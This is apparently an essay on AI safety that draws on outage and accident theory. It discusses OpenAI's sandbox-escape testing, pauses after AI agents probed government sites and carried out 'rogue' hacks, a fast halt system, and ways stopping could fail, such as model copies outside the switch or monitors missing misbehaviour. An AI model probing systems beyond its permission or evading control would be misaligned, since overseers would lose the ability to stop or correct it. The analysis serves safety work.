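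In *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that complex systems become reliable when their owners repeatedly break and repair them, because no checklist can cover every way they might fail. OpenAI now tests its isolated training environment in much the same way, by having groups of its strongest models try to break out of it. This is useful, but it finds only the gaps that current models can find, and the next model may find others. By contrast, a server that survives a failure test today will probably survive the same failure next month.

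Schneier and Raghavan also explain that companies often neglect such defences because spare systems and slow releases cost money every day, while the damage from a rare disaster falls mostly on other people. They think an executive looking at these incentives would gamble on sending an update to everyone at once. AI companies face a similar temptation, and the fear that a rival will get ahead while they are being careful makes it stronger.

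Limits on retries correspond roughly to the limits on self-improvement that Ord suggests, such as a monthly cap on capability gains or a mandatory pause at certain capability levels. But capability is harder to measure. Engineers can count requests exactly, while a developer could stay under a monthly cap by choosing a test on which its model improved slowly.

Of the safeguards against cascading failures, redundancy carries over least to self-improving AI. A second server helps when the first stops working, but a second copy of a model with the wrong aims has the same wrong aims. Even a different model could share the flaw if the laboratory trained both on the same data.

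Theories of accidents suggest why some defences transfer better than others. *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, argues that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and depend on one another so closely that people have no time to step in. AWS's 2025 outage fits this description well. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control, since an accident can happen even when every part works as specified. Applying either theory to self-improvement is an inference, but Leveson's seems to fit better, because a loop could produce highly capable AI with the wrong aims even if no part of it were broken.

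### Stopping the loop on purpose

OpenAI has shown that a leading laboratory can still pause its work on advanced models. After the incident of 20 September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and it also stopped running them with tools. This was its second pause in three months, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company expected to have to pause again. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted with tighter security and no internet access.

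OpenAI has also built a faster way to stop its research models. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function. If the Control Room itself fails, the models' output stops too, which avoids the problem AWS had in 2015.

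The improvement is large at OpenAI's current scale. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company used 10,000 agents together on one famous mathematical problem. That many agents do 25,000 hours of work in two and a half hours, or about twelve years' worth for one person, and about 97 hours of work in 35 seconds.

Those 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop. The delay before that could be much longer, because a person has to notice the problem, believe the alert and be willing to interrupt expensive work. If the monitors missed a model's misbehavior, nobody would decide to stop it, so a fast switch wouldn't help.

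Several developments could make stopping harder. A halt switch reaches only the machines connected to it, so a copy of a model elsewhere would keep running. Shorter cycles would let more happen before anyone reacted. A laboratory that came to depend on its agents for monitoring, security and repairs would lose those services when it stopped the agents. AWS had a similar problem when EC2 could not manage its machines without DynamoDB. None of these problems prevented OpenAI from pausing in September, when people could still run the company without its best models.

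Competition is already a problem. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some of its training. But in August, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) had reported that both companies were slowing some of their work but neither was stopping. Anthropic says a single laboratory could pause immediately but would achieve much less than a joint pause, because it would mainly put a different company in front. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

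Verifying a joint pause would be difficult, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use chips that have many other purposes. The pause would also need rules on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. An outage needs no such agreement, because everyone can tell when the service is working again. OpenAI itself judged whether it had met its stated condition for restarting in September, which was that it was "confident" it had additional safeguards.
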